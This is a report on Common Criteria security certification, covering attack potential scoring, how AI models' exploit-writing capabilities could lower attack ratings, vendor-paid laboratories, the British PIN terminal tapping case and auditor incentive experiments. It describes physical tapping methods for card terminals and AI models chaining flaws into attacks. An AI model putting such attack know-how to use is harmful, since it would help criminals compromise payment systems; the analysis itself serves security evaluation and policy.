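| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0; 1 week 1; 2 weeks 2; 1 month 4; 2 months 7; 3 months 10; 4 months 13; 5 months 15; 6 months 17; longer 19 |
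| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialized 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke types 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. A proficient person is familiar with how this type of product behaves. An expert also understands the underlying algorithms and protocols, as well as the techniques for devising new attacks. Restricted knowledge is what the vendor shares under a non-disclosure agreement, and critical knowledge is what only a few individuals have. Access is "easy" if the attacker needs less than a day with the product and fewer than ten samples of it. Specialized equipment, such as tools for measuring a chip's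 power consumption, takes some effort to get. Bespoke equipment is specially made, very expensive or subject to controls on distribution.

Evaluators then convert the total into a rating:

| Score of a successful attack | Rating | Components the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 |
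| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

A low score is bad for the vendor because it means the attack is easy. A single successful attack with too low a score is enough to fail the product.

The manual includes an example in which users choose a pass number of four to six digits without repeated digits or simple sequences. In the worst case, a user picks only four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 numbers, or 5,026 after removing 14 sequences. The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong guess, but it resets the count every five minutes. An attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without triggering the lock. On average the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, which takes about 42 hours. A layman with standard equipment could do this, and the manual gives the attack a score of 1. Evaluators have to analyze attacks as well as test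 functions because a lock like this one would work as described and pass a functional test.

### An attack worth 13 points

Suppose an expert (6 points) needs two weeks (2) to break a product, using public information (0), easy access (1) and specialized equipment (4). The total is 13, which is Enhanced-Basic. The product fails AVA_VAN.3, AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, so it cannot get a certificate at EAL4 or above.

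A product can still get a certificate at EAL2 or EAL3 when the evaluators know that an attack works, if the attack takes a stronger attacker than the level assumes. The evaluators report the weakness as a *residual vulnerability*. According to guidance from FMV, the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration, Swedish evaluators at AVA_VAN.2 have to report residual vulnerabilities only in the next category up, Enhanced-Basic. FMV reasons that evaluators will typically not notice attacks that need much more than that.

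The verdict at EAL4 is also very sensitive to judgment. If the attack took 15 days instead of 14, the time factor would rise from 2 points to 4 and the total to 15. The attack would then be rated Moderate and the product would pass AVA_VAN.3. Common Criteria guidance lets evaluators reduce such jumps by choosing a value between those in the table when a factor is close to a boundary. But choosing that value is another judgment, and in this example a single extra point would change the result. The guidance describes the values as "not mathematically proven" and notes that they may need adjusting for particular technologies. Two competent laboratories could therefore disagree about the same attack without either making a mistake.

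### How AI could lower the score

The score depends on what attackers can do, so it can fall while the product stays the same. The next table illustrates the arithmetic by changing only the time and expertise in the invented example.

| Who attacks, and for how long | Sum | Rating | Highest level still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, two weeks | 2 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 13 | Enhanced-Basic | EAL3 |
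| Expert, one day | 0 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 11 | Enhanced-Basic | EAL3 |
| Proficient person, two weeks | 2 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10 | Enhanced-Basic | EAL3 |
| Proficient person, one week | 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 9 | Basic | None |
| Layman, one day | 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 5 | Basic | None |

Even cutting the expert's time to a day does not change the rating. But if an AI tool lets a merely proficient person do the same work in a week, the product fails at every level, including EAL1. The manual mentions a similar case, in which other people create and freely distribute attack tools that take little expertise to use.

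Research from 2026 shows more clearly that AI reduces the expertise an attack needs than that it reduces the time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic released in April to participants in a programme for securing important software. The review combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can turn a weakness into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic found that earlier models could rarely write an attack that runs code of the attacker's choice, whereas Mythos Preview often could, even with minimal information about the weakness. An evaluator using the points table would normally expect such work to need an expert. *Our evaluation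 of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

It is less clear how much faster the model finds new weaknesses. In May 2026, 21 notable organizations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the rise may partly reflect more searching. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that leading models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. The points table assigns 19 points to a year and 4 to three weeks, but the company was describing a year's testing effort, not a single attack. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

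AI could also affect ratings in ways the example leaves out. Evaluators may rate an attack as impossible if it takes longer than the opportunity lasts, such as when it needs two weeks and the customer changes the secret key every week. A tool that cut the attack to three days would remove that protection. The manual also warns that several weaknesses may be more serious together than they are when scored separately. Epoch AI reports that Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare both saw Mythos Preview combine minor flaws into serious attacks.

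The tool counts as equipment, so its availability matters. A model that only selected organizations can use arguably fits the description of bespoke equipment, which is worth 7 points. The proficient attacker's score would then be 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 7 = 12, which is Enhanced-Basic again. If the AI company later put an equivalent model on general sale, the score would fall back to 9, so its business decision could change the rating of a product it has never seen.

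This effect is probably weaker for physical attacks on hardware. An attack that needs bespoke equipment and at least a hundred samples scores 17 under the general table, even if a layman can finish it in a day. AI may help attackers interpret measurements, but they still have to obtain the samples.

### Whether the levels reward documents

Some of the evaluators' instructions fit Shapiro's comparison of EAL4 with an audit of paperwork. Evaluators must check that the documentation of the vendor's functional tests includes test plans, expected results and actual results, and that the plans describe each test in enough detail for someone to repeat it. At EAL4, three of the four testing components concern the vendor's tests and records. In the fourth, ATE_IND.2, the evaluators run tests themselves. Those tests check whether functions work as described, so only AVA_VAN requires the evaluators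 to attack the product.

The length of the instructions gives a rough idea of the balance. The counts below cover the components in each level and come from the contents list of ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the final draft of the 2026 methodology.

| What the evaluators work on | Pages at EAL2 | Pages at EAL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Security target | 33 | 33 |
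| Design, including source code at EAL4 | 12 | 21 |
| Manuals | 6 | 6 |
| Vendor's development and delivery process | 5 | 14 |
| Vendor's own tests | 4 | 7 |
| Evaluators' own tests | 5 | 5 |
| Vulnerability analysis and attacks | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 72 | 95 |

Vulnerability analysis takes up about a tenth of the instructions at both levels. Of the 23 pages that EAL4 adds, 21 concern the design, the development process and the vendor's tests. Pages are a poor measure of effort, because a two-line instruction to attack a product can take weeks to carry out. Counting the 20-page annex on vulnerability assessment would also raise the share to a quarter or slightly more. Still, the criticism is largely right about what a vendor has to do to move up the scale, most clearly at the step from EAL2 to EAL3, where the vendor supplies more evidence but the vulnerability analysis requirement (AVA_VAN)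 stays the same.

Evaluators first analyze each possible attack theoretically and then run penetration tests "if necessary". They often estimate how hard an attack would be to carry out instead of performing it in full, but they must document their reasons.

But reading documents also helps evaluators attack the product. Someone with the design and source code can find weaknesses that an outsider would need months to discover, and from AVA_VAN.3 upwards evaluators rely heavily on that evidence in their search. They can also run the product in a debugging mode, look for code that no documented function uses and check whether it is a back door. Shapiro's comparison to an audit therefore fits the checks that records are complete much better than it fits the study of the design. How much a vendor's documents contribute to security depends on whether evaluators use them to look for attacks, and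 the evaluation level does not show how well they did so.

### What smart card evaluators do differently

Smart card evaluations follow the same standard, but specialists have put much more work into defining the attacks. A speaker at CARDIS (2012), a smart card research conference, said that some of the most important work is deciding which attacks to try and how to interpret the results. Evaluators share catalogues of attack methods so that different laboratories attempt comparable attacks. A laboratory must qualify before it can evaluate smart cards, and must then keep its skills close to the state of the art.

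The specialists also maintain their own scoring guide, Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which adapts the general method using experience from past evaluations. Manufacturers contributed through an industry initiative, ISCI, and a group of hardware attack specialists called JHAS. The guide is more than 60 pages long and includes worked ratings for tasks as specific as removing the package around a chip. The European Union's certification scheme, the EUCC, has adopted the method, and the EU's cybersecurity agency published version 2 of its edition, ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), in February 2025. A separate guide, Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), covers larger devices that protect their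 contents with a secure enclosure.

Smart card evaluators rate the *identification* of an attack separately from its *exploitation*. An expert may need months to find a weakness, but repeating the attack on another card with the expert's instructions may take a few hours. Separate ratings let a buyer who reads the analysis see whether an attack is difficult every time or only the first time. They would also be a sensible way to record the effect of AI tools, which may speed up one stage more than the other.

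Smart card practice addresses much of the complaint about documents, because the catalogues give evaluators a minimum set of attacks to consider however good the vendor's paperwork is. Several highly rated products have still turned out to have serious flaws. The practice also depends on conditions that most products lack. Smart cards are small and similar to one another, and their makers have been willing to discuss attacks with laboratories for years.

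Software is harder to treat this way. A working group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes specifications for secure digital services, is trying to develop comparable ratings for software. The group rates attacks with the JHAS method, but it also needs ways to examine large amounts of complex code in limited time, check long lists of public vulnerabilities and deal with flaws that nobody can prove exploitable. Standards writers have begun similar work for AI. A March 2026 statement from the Common Criteria users' forum, CCUF (2026), lists a project, ISO/IEC 25959, on applying attack potential to deep learning technology.

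## Who tests, who checks the testers and who pays

The result of a vulnerability analysis depends on how hard the evaluators look and how many points they give each attack. Under the Common Criteria, most evaluators work for commercial laboratories that the vendor chooses and pays. The system relies on the certification body's review to offset the laboratory's interest in keeping its customer.

### From accreditation to certificate

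A laboratory first needs accreditation, usually under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard on the competence of testing and calibration laboratories in any field. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which accredits American laboratories, adds technical requirements for Common Criteria work in its handbook, Horlick's *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) information technology security testing* (2005). According to NSA, assessors analyze the laboratory's quality system and procedures, set a proficiency test on the Common Criteria and the evaluators' manual, and inspect the premises. Since 2018, American laboratories have had to complete a commercial evaluation every year to stay accredited, up from one every two years.

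The national scheme then decides whether the laboratory may carry out evaluations under it. Common Criteria's official list, *Licensed Laboratories*, groups approved laboratories by country. Germany's entries include TÜV Informationstechnik, a company in Essen. India's include a private laboratory in Mumbai and a government one in New Delhi.

The vendor signs a contract with one of these laboratories and supplies the evidence. Writing a security target and its supporting design documents takes specialist knowledge, so vendors often hire consultants. If those consultants also work as evaluators, they could end up assessing their own work. An American accreditation checklist, NIST (2005), requires laboratories to prevent staff from developing or advising on a product and then evaluating it. The rule refers to staff, so it appears to let one company sell both advice and evaluation if different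 people do the work.

The evaluators give each requirement a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, and the product passes only if every verdict is a pass. If they find a problem, the vendor can usually correct the product or the documents and try again. If the vendor gives up, the product never appears on the list of certified products, so buyers can't see how often evaluations fail.

The laboratory explains its verdicts in an *evaluation technical report* and sends it to the certification body. If the body's reviewers are satisfied, it issues the certificate and publishes a shorter *certification report*. The table shows which documents buyers can normally read.

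| Document | Who writes it | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Security target | Vendor or its consultants | Yes, sometimes with sensitive details removed |
| Design documents, source code and test records | Vendor or its consultants | No |
| Evaluation technical report | Laboratory | No, because it draws on the vendor's confidential material |
| Certification report | Certification body | Yes |

The document that would best show how thoroughly the evaluators searched for flaws is confidential, for the good reason that a detailed account of attempted attacks could help the next attacker. As a result, only the certification body can judge how careful the work was, and it relies largely on what the laboratory has written. A reviewer can spot a missing test or a weak argument more easily than a flaw that the evaluators never noticed.

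### The vendor as customer

The Ware Report, a 1970 study in which an American task force warned about shared computers, recommended that technical experts test each system on behalf of the authority responsible for running it. The NSA followed this principle when it evaluated products under the Orange Book. Under the European criteria, ITSEC, the vendor arranged the evaluation instead of the government that relied on the product. Anderson (2020) calls this change a "pernicious innovation" in *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*. The Common Criteria kept the ITSEC model.

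By Anderson's account, a government evaluation under the Orange Book could take two or three years at the taxpayer's expense, and products were always obsolete by the time they reached the list of evaluated products. Commercial laboratories could add staff when demand rose, and vendors had a reason to avoid delays. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, accept that there were good economic reasons for the change to commercial laboratories.

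Critics object that the vendor wants a certificate, not a search for flaws. It will therefore prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner, and a laboratory known for being difficult may lose work to its competitors. Laboratories do compete on speed. Lazarus Alliance, a candidate for American accreditation, for example, advertises "expedited certification results without sacrificing quality". A buyer cannot tell from outside whether a faster laboratory is less thorough or just better organized.

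A vendor may also be able to choose the country where its product is evaluated. Anderson writes that the industry considers German evaluations almost impossibly difficult and Dutch ones moderately difficult, while Spain and Hungary let laboratories go easy on sponsors. He estimates that a German evaluation costs perhaps three times as much as a Hungarian one. He adds that nobody inside the system can say this publicly without causing a diplomatic incident. He gives no figures for rejected products or missed flaws, so this is an informed insider's opinion rather than a measurement of each country's strictness.

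Vendors can also choose the requirements, because anyone can propose a protection profile and have a laboratory evaluate it. In 1999 a group of companies including the cash machine makers Diebold and NCR produced a profile for these machines that "elected not to include any security policy" and relied on the developer to document vulnerabilities.

A vendor would have less reason to look for a lenient laboratory if it paid for the damage when a certified product failed, but the product's users usually pay. The standard does not cover how evaluation results are used and assigns no liability, and Anderson argues that certificates have often protected organizations from blame, particularly in banking and the public sector. Customers sometimes punish a supplier. In 2006 Shell withdrew card terminals from its British fuel stations after criminals tampered with them, and the supplier, Trintech,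 sold its terminal business and left the market. But Shell is a very large customer, and most shops take whatever terminal their bank offers.

### The PIN terminals

The best-known example of these problems involves the terminals where shoppers insert a bank card and type a PIN. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two of the most widely used models in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, in *Thinking inside the box*. They bought two of each online for less than $20 apiece.

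British cards at the time carried both a chip and a magnetic strip. In a shop, the card sent the terminal its details, including a copy of the data on the strip, and the terminal sent the card the PIN, both unencrypted. Anyone who recorded this exchange could make a counterfeit strip card and use it with the PIN at cash machines abroad and at some in Britain. The terminal therefore had to keep attackers away from the wire that carried the exchange.

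Both terminal models had passed Visa's evaluation. To qualify, a manufacturer had to show either that defeating the terminal's tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or that inserting a PIN-stealing bug would trigger detection, take more than ten hours or cost more than $25,000. The Ingenico had also passed what APACS, the British banks' trade association, called a Common Criteria evaluation. Its protection profile required the terminal to resist PIN-tapping devices, either by detecting them with high probability or by responding automatically so that the security policy still held.

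The Ingenico had a switch that detected the opening of its case, a mesh of sensors to detect drilling, and a processing module embedded in hard resin. It also had a compartment at the back that anyone could open, meant for optional expansion cards. A contact point about a millimetre wide on the circuit board behind the compartment carried the unencrypted data. The researchers reached it by pushing a bent paperclip through a hole in the compartment's plastic wall. The tap left no external marks, and the compartment had room for a small recorder.

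Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson tapped the Dione by drilling a 0.8 mm hole in the back and pushing a 4 cm needle into a connector inside. With practice, tapping either the Dione or the Ingenico took minutes. The equipment for recording and analyzing transactions cost a couple of hundred pounds, according to their question-and-answer page, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*. They repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for the BBC programme *Newsnight*, capturing a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the tamper detection. The journalist and the shop's owner had consented.

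In both models, the designers had protected the banks' and merchants' cryptographic keys fairly well but the customer's PIN badly. An industry insider told the researchers that the individual modules of a closely related product met or exceeded best practice, but that nobody had told their designers how the modules fitted into the whole system's security. The banks had also made the PIN harder to protect by issuing cards that could not handle an encrypted PIN, which saved perhaps $1 a card across 70 million accounts.

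### "Evaluated" but not "certified"

In November 2007 the researchers sent a draft to APACS, Visa, both manufacturers and GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that then acted as the national certification body. They asked to see the evaluation reports and asked whether the terminals would lose their approval and the laboratories their licences. Visa downloaded the draft but never acknowledged it. Ingenico did not answer the questions. Verifone, which by then owned Dione, referred the researchers to the other organizations.

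APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and refused to withdraw the terminals. It argued that tampering was harder than the researchers described, that criminals had simpler methods and that few terminals had been compromised. The researchers replied that defendants in two criminal cases then under way were accused of stealing eight-figure sums. APACS also refused to name the laboratories, because the evaluations were covered by non-disclosure agreements. It said it knew of no credible evaluation method, in security or elsewhere, with public reports.

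GCHQ, by contrast, told them that the recognition arrangement requires the report on any certified Common Criteria product to be public. The Ingenico terminal had no public report because no certification body had ever certified it. A laboratory licensed for Common Criteria work had evaluated it and reported to APACS, which approved the terminal. APACS would not even reveal which country had licensed the laboratory.

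The terminal was therefore "Common Criteria evaluated" but not "Common Criteria certified". Certification would have required a government body to check that the security target was appropriate and that the laboratory had tested the product properly. In February 2008, the researchers found no PIN terminals on the official list. A shopkeeper could easily have missed the distinction, since that list was titled "List of evaluated products". GCHQ said it would object to a false claim of certification but not to the word "evaluated". One of the researchers had seen expert witnesses for the banks rely in court on the claim that a terminal was "certified". At the time, banks routinely accused customers who disputed withdrawals of carelessness or fraud.

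The missing step also removed the threat that the laboratory would lose its licence. APACS said any decision about the licence was up to the certification body that had granted it. But that body probably did not know about the evaluation, and outsiders could not complain to it without knowing which country it was in.

The case is weaker evidence against certified products than its fame suggests, because the review that is supposed to correct a lenient laboratory never took place. It also does not prove that the laboratory was lenient. The researchers suspected that no cheap, compact terminal could meet the requirements. They described an attack, not yet built, that would bypass all the tamper protection by placing a thin circuit inside the card slot, between the card and the reader. If they were right, an honest laboratory would have had to fail every terminal on the market. The case does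 show that a licensed laboratory could pass a product that plainly missed its written requirements, with no visible penalty for the laboratory or the organization that approved the product.

### An experiment on who pays

A single case cannot show whether testers report differently when the company they test chooses and pays them. The closest thing to a direct test is a two-year pollution-control experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

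Since 1996 Gujarat had required its most polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the factory's air emissions and waste water, and reported to the regulator. On paper the safeguards resembled those for security laboratories. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for false reports, and they could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet factories in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when doing the work properly at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

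The sample consisted of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks and without warning.
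- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of the factories that still hired their own auditors. The table uses these late rechecks to compare the two systems. The middle rows cover particulate matter, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, and "just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

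| | Factory hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Usual fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Audits that put particulates just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecks that put particulates just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often audits than rechecks found compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the particulate limit, but the rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

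Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at factories in the reformed group, so the reform probably did not just attract more honest firms. Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group, mostly because the worst polluters had cut back. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations, so factories slightly over the limit had less to fear from an honest report.

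The experiment cannot isolate the effect of payment, because every factory in the reformed group got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomized its timing. They argue that the parts depended on one another. Auditors could have pocketed the higher fee and still invented the readings if nobody rechecked them, and factories could have kept looking for auditors known to be lenient without random assignment.

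### How much of this applies to security

The researchers believe that the conflict of interest exists in every market where the company under audit hires the auditor. That would include tests of AI models by evaluators whom the developer selects. They caution, however, that the size of the effect may differ in other sectors. The most relevant finding for the Common Criteria is that certified auditors filed false reports on a large scale even though they could formally lose their licences, and that nobody was checking their measurements.

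Certification bodies examine the laboratory's report before issuing each certificate, whereas Gujarat's regulator distrusted the audits so much that its review was mostly a formality. The amount of cheating in Gujarat is therefore a poor guide to the amount in security laboratories.

Recheck results are also much harder to interpret in security than in pollution testing. Two technicians who sample the same chimney a few days apart should get similar numbers. If a second laboratory breaks a product that the first one passed, the first may have been careless, or the second may have had a new idea or used a technique published since the first test. If the second laboratory finds nothing, both may have missed the same flaw. A bonus for matching the recheck would be easy to calculate for pollution, but in security it could reward evaluators for agreeing with one another. It would make more sense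 for a certification body to recheck whether a laboratory had carried out the tests it reported.

Random assignment also has a drawback, because evaluators need time to understand a complicated product and a vendor that returns with a new version benefits from a laboratory that already knows the old one. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, giving the example of accountants who have to learn a client's books. A central fund with fixed fees would be simpler to copy, but security evaluations vary so much in size that someone would have to set a fair price for each.

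### Whether the certifiers keep laboratories honest

GCHQ responded to the charge of a race to the bottom by saying that the certification body directly helps maintain the quality of each evaluation. The body can send a report back or refuse the certificate, and the scheme can withdraw a laboratory's licence, which would end the laboratory's Common Criteria business in that country. Certifiers from different countries also check one another's schemes. Anderson, although a severe critic, grants that a committee of officials from European intelligence agencies kept smart card evaluations honest for a while.

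In the United States, NIST (2018) formalized this threat by introducing penalty points for laboratories, modelled on those for bad drivers. NIAP assigns the points when it reviews evaluation reports.

| Problem | Points |
|---|---|
| Poor project management, such as an out-of-date schedule | 1 |
| A technicality, such as missing documentation | 3 |
| A security-related problem or an inaccurate description of the product | 5 |

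A laboratory that collects 12 points within its two-year accreditation period faces suspension, and the total returns to zero when the period ends. Two security-related problems add up to 10 points, which isn't enough for suspension on its own. Four cases of missing documentation add up to 12 and lead to suspension. The system was still in force when NIST last updated its page *Common Criteria Testing LAP* in April 2025.

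This improves on an unspecified threat, because a laboratory can see how close it is to losing its accreditation. But NIAP gives points for problems it can find in a report, so a laboratory that overlooks a serious flaw and documents its work perfectly would probably get no points. The rules also do not mention flaws that come to light after certification.

There is little evidence that certifiers use their powers. NIST's announcement mentions evaluations that ended early or ran late because of faulty work, so NIAP evidently does not approve everything it receives, but the announcement includes no laboratory names or numbers. Drimer and colleagues wrote in 2008 that agencies appeared never to have removed a laboratory's approval, and suggested that they feared undermining confidence in the system or driving the work abroad. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no revocation by 2012. Anderson wrote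 in 2020 that no laboratory had lost its licence under the older European scheme. He is an author of all three works, so they do not independently confirm each other, but a single well-documented revocation would have refuted them.

A lack of suspensions could also mean that the threat of suspension leads laboratories to correct their mistakes early. Outsiders cannot distinguish this from lax enforcement without knowing how many reports certifiers reject and how many points they assign.

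Reputation is the remaining safeguard. A laboratory whose certified products keep failing should eventually lose customers, and Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that more accurate auditors in Gujarat could charge more. But vendors choose the laboratory, and many value a quick certificate more than a strict one. Murdoch and colleagues report complaints from laboratories with high standards that they had lost business as a result. A slow or expensive laboratory would make the same complaint, but the complaints are consistent with vendors' incentives.

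Drimer and colleagues proposed that certification bodies pay for missed flaws in equipment that the public has to rely on. Anyone who found a vulnerability and disclosed it responsibly would get $10,000 for a product evaluated at EAL3 and $100,000 for one at EAL4. This would give the certification body a financial reason to discipline careless laboratories, and it could in turn require vendors to post bonds. The rewards would also encourage people to look for vulnerabilities. More than 200 types of PIN terminal had been on sale in Europe, and the researchers believed theirs was the first open evaluation of any of them. Merchants who helped them had insisted on anonymity because they feared their banks.

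The proposal would bring rechecks like Gujarat's to security certification without requiring two laboratories to agree, since a working attack is hard to dispute. It could also tempt certification bodies to argue that a reported flaw lay outside the evaluated configuration. A body that had to pay $100,000 per flaw might well certify fewer complicated products, or certify them only against narrower claims.

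## Replacing assurance levels with fixed tests for each product type

A certification body can discipline a careless laboratory more easily if it knows exactly what the laboratory should have done. Under the assurance levels, evaluators largely decide which attacks to try and how far to pursue them. From about 2009, the American scheme, NIAP, removed much of this discretion. It now expects a product to conform exactly to an approved protection profile, which comes with tests that every laboratory must run.

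### Why NIAP gave up on the levels

Vendors and their customers had complained for years. In Washington Technology's *Could Common Criteria be better with vendor input?* (2007), Wesley Higaki, who ran product certification at the security company Symantec, said his Defense Department customers were dissatisfied because the scheme neither made their products more secure nor helped them get their systems approved. He called it "just a procurement hurdle". In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), NIAP's director, Audrey Dale, acknowledged the industry's frustration but warned that there was a limit to how much change vendors could expect.

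One complaint was that evaluations took too long. In January 2009, NIAP's *Products and Protection Profiles in Evaluation* listed 81 evaluations in progress. Alcatel-Lucent had started one in June 2008, for a firewall at EAL4 with an added requirement for fixing flaws. The company first expected the evaluation to take nine months, but the estimate had already grown to a year. Critics pointed out that some products had a life cycle of only 18 months, according to Route Fifty's *Changes in store for Common Criteria* (2010). The consultancy Corsec, in *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*, blames an "arms race" over assurance levels for making evaluations slower and more expensive.

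The results were also hard to compare. An industry discussion draft, *Common Criteria: Embrace, Reform, Extend* (2011), complained that laboratories often lacked consistent, objective results, and argued that no single evaluation method could suit every kind of product. Although the draft otherwise argued the vendors' case for cheaper and faster certification, it admitted that vendors had used their own security targets to set very specific limits on what a laboratory would examine, which confused customers.

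Accounts of the reform give different dates, probably because NIAP introduced it in stages. In January 2009, NIAP still had rules for evaluating products that claimed no profile. *EAL Certification is Dead*, by the vendor Forum Systems, dates the change to October 2009. Route Fifty reported that in early 2010 NIAP announced it would accept only products that claimed an American profile. If no such profile existed, NIAP might consider the product only at EAL2. Another vendor, Black Box, says that in 2013 NIAP stopped accepting evaluations based on assurance levels.

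The new profiles came with *assurance activities*, now usually called evaluation activities, which specify what the evaluator should read, which tests to run and what result to expect. The laboratory atsec defended the idea on its blog in March 2013, saying it made little sense for evaluators to follow a "vague" calculation of attack potential when the profile's writers could tailor the evaluation to the technology.

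### One requirement under both methods

The current network device profile, written by the ND iTC, requires a device to protect its own software updates (FPT_TUD_EXT.1), because anyone who can install altered software on a switch controls it. Administrators must be able to see which version is running and start an update themselves. The device must check a digital signature or certificate before installing an update.

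ND iTC (2025) prescribes the evaluator's work in a companion document. The evaluator first checks that the vendor has described where updates come from, how the device authenticates them and what happens if the check fails. The manual has to explain the procedure to administrators. Then come two tests:

1. The evaluator notes the current version, installs a genuine update and confirms that the version number has changed as it should.
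2. The evaluator tries to install three illegitimate updates: a genuine one altered with an editing tool, one with no signature, and one with a well-formed signature from an unknown key. The device must reject all three and still report the same version as before.

The evaluator repeats both tests for every update method the device supports, such as manual and automatic updates. If the evaluator cannot complete an activity successfully, the product fails. The certification body can agree to change or drop an activity, but only in rare cases.

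An EAL4 evaluation of the same function would start from the general method and leave the choice of attacks to the evaluator.

| | Network device profile | EAL4 |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator reads | Security target, manuals, a list of hardware and software components | Also the design of individual modules and source code |
| Bad updates to try | The three prescribed kinds | Any that the evaluator's analysis suggests |
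| Attacker to resist | Basic | Enhanced-Basic |
| Result needed | The device rejects all three | No workable attack scores 13 points or less |
| What another laboratory would do | The same tests | Possibly quite different ones |

An EAL4 evaluator might ask, for example, whether an attacker could trick an administrator into installing an old version that has a genuine signature and a known flaw. The profile's tests do not cover this. ND iTC deliberately permits older versions, because an owner may need to undo a faulty update. The EAL4 evaluator could also check the code that opens the update file for mistakes that an attacker could exploit before the device checks the signature.

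But the EAL4 method doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will think of either attack. Another evaluator might accept the vendor's design after a quick reading and spend the time on the login function. Under the prescribed tests, every laboratory has to try three obvious forgeries, but none has to look for a cleverer one.

The profile would rank very low on the old scale because it demands 14 assurance components, the 13 in EAL1 plus a statement of the security problem. Keyfactor's *Common Criteria Evaluation*, a vendor's guide, warns readers not to mistake this for a low level, since it is exactly what the profile specifies. The warning is fair about functions, because the prescribed tests are much more detailed than anything in EAL1, but the profile doesn't require the product to resist a stronger attacker than EAL1 does.

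### How a community writes and revises a profile

American agencies could not write all these profiles alone in a form that other countries would accept. The 2011 industry draft said that governments had sometimes written profiles without vendors, and that this was slow and produced requirements that did not fit the products. It proposed separate technical communities for routers, operating systems, smart cards and other product types, and called for the first mutually recognized profiles within eight months. The network device community published its first *collaborative* profile in February 2015, about three years later than proposed.

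This community, the ND iTC, grew out of a working group set up by the Common Criteria's development board. People ask to join by e-mail. Vendors help write the tests for their own products, alongside the laboratories that will run those tests and the officials who will review the results.

The first version took just under six months from public draft to release. The community published the draft on 5 September 2014 and revised it in October after public comments. It then sent the draft to the development board, made further changes in January and released version 1.0 on 27 February 2015. The published history doesn't cover the work before the first draft, so the full time was longer. Later versions took longer to appear.

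| Version | Release | Months since the last | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2015 | – | First release |
| 2.0 | May 2017 | 26 | Added products made up of several devices; corrected in March 2018 after evaluators' comments |
| 2.1 | September 2018 | 17 | |
| 2.2 | December 2019 | 15 | Corrected in March 2020 (2.2e) |
| 3.0 | April 2023 | 40 | Corrected in December 2023 (3.0e) |
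| 4.0 | November 2025 | 32 | Follows CC:2022 |

American vendors also have to wait for NIAP to approve each version. Approval usually took about a month, according to atsec's *NDcPP v2.1 has been published*. NIAP (2020) endorsed version 2.2e four days after its release, but said in the same statement that it expected further updates from the subgroups working on certificates and on TLS, a protocol for encrypted connections.

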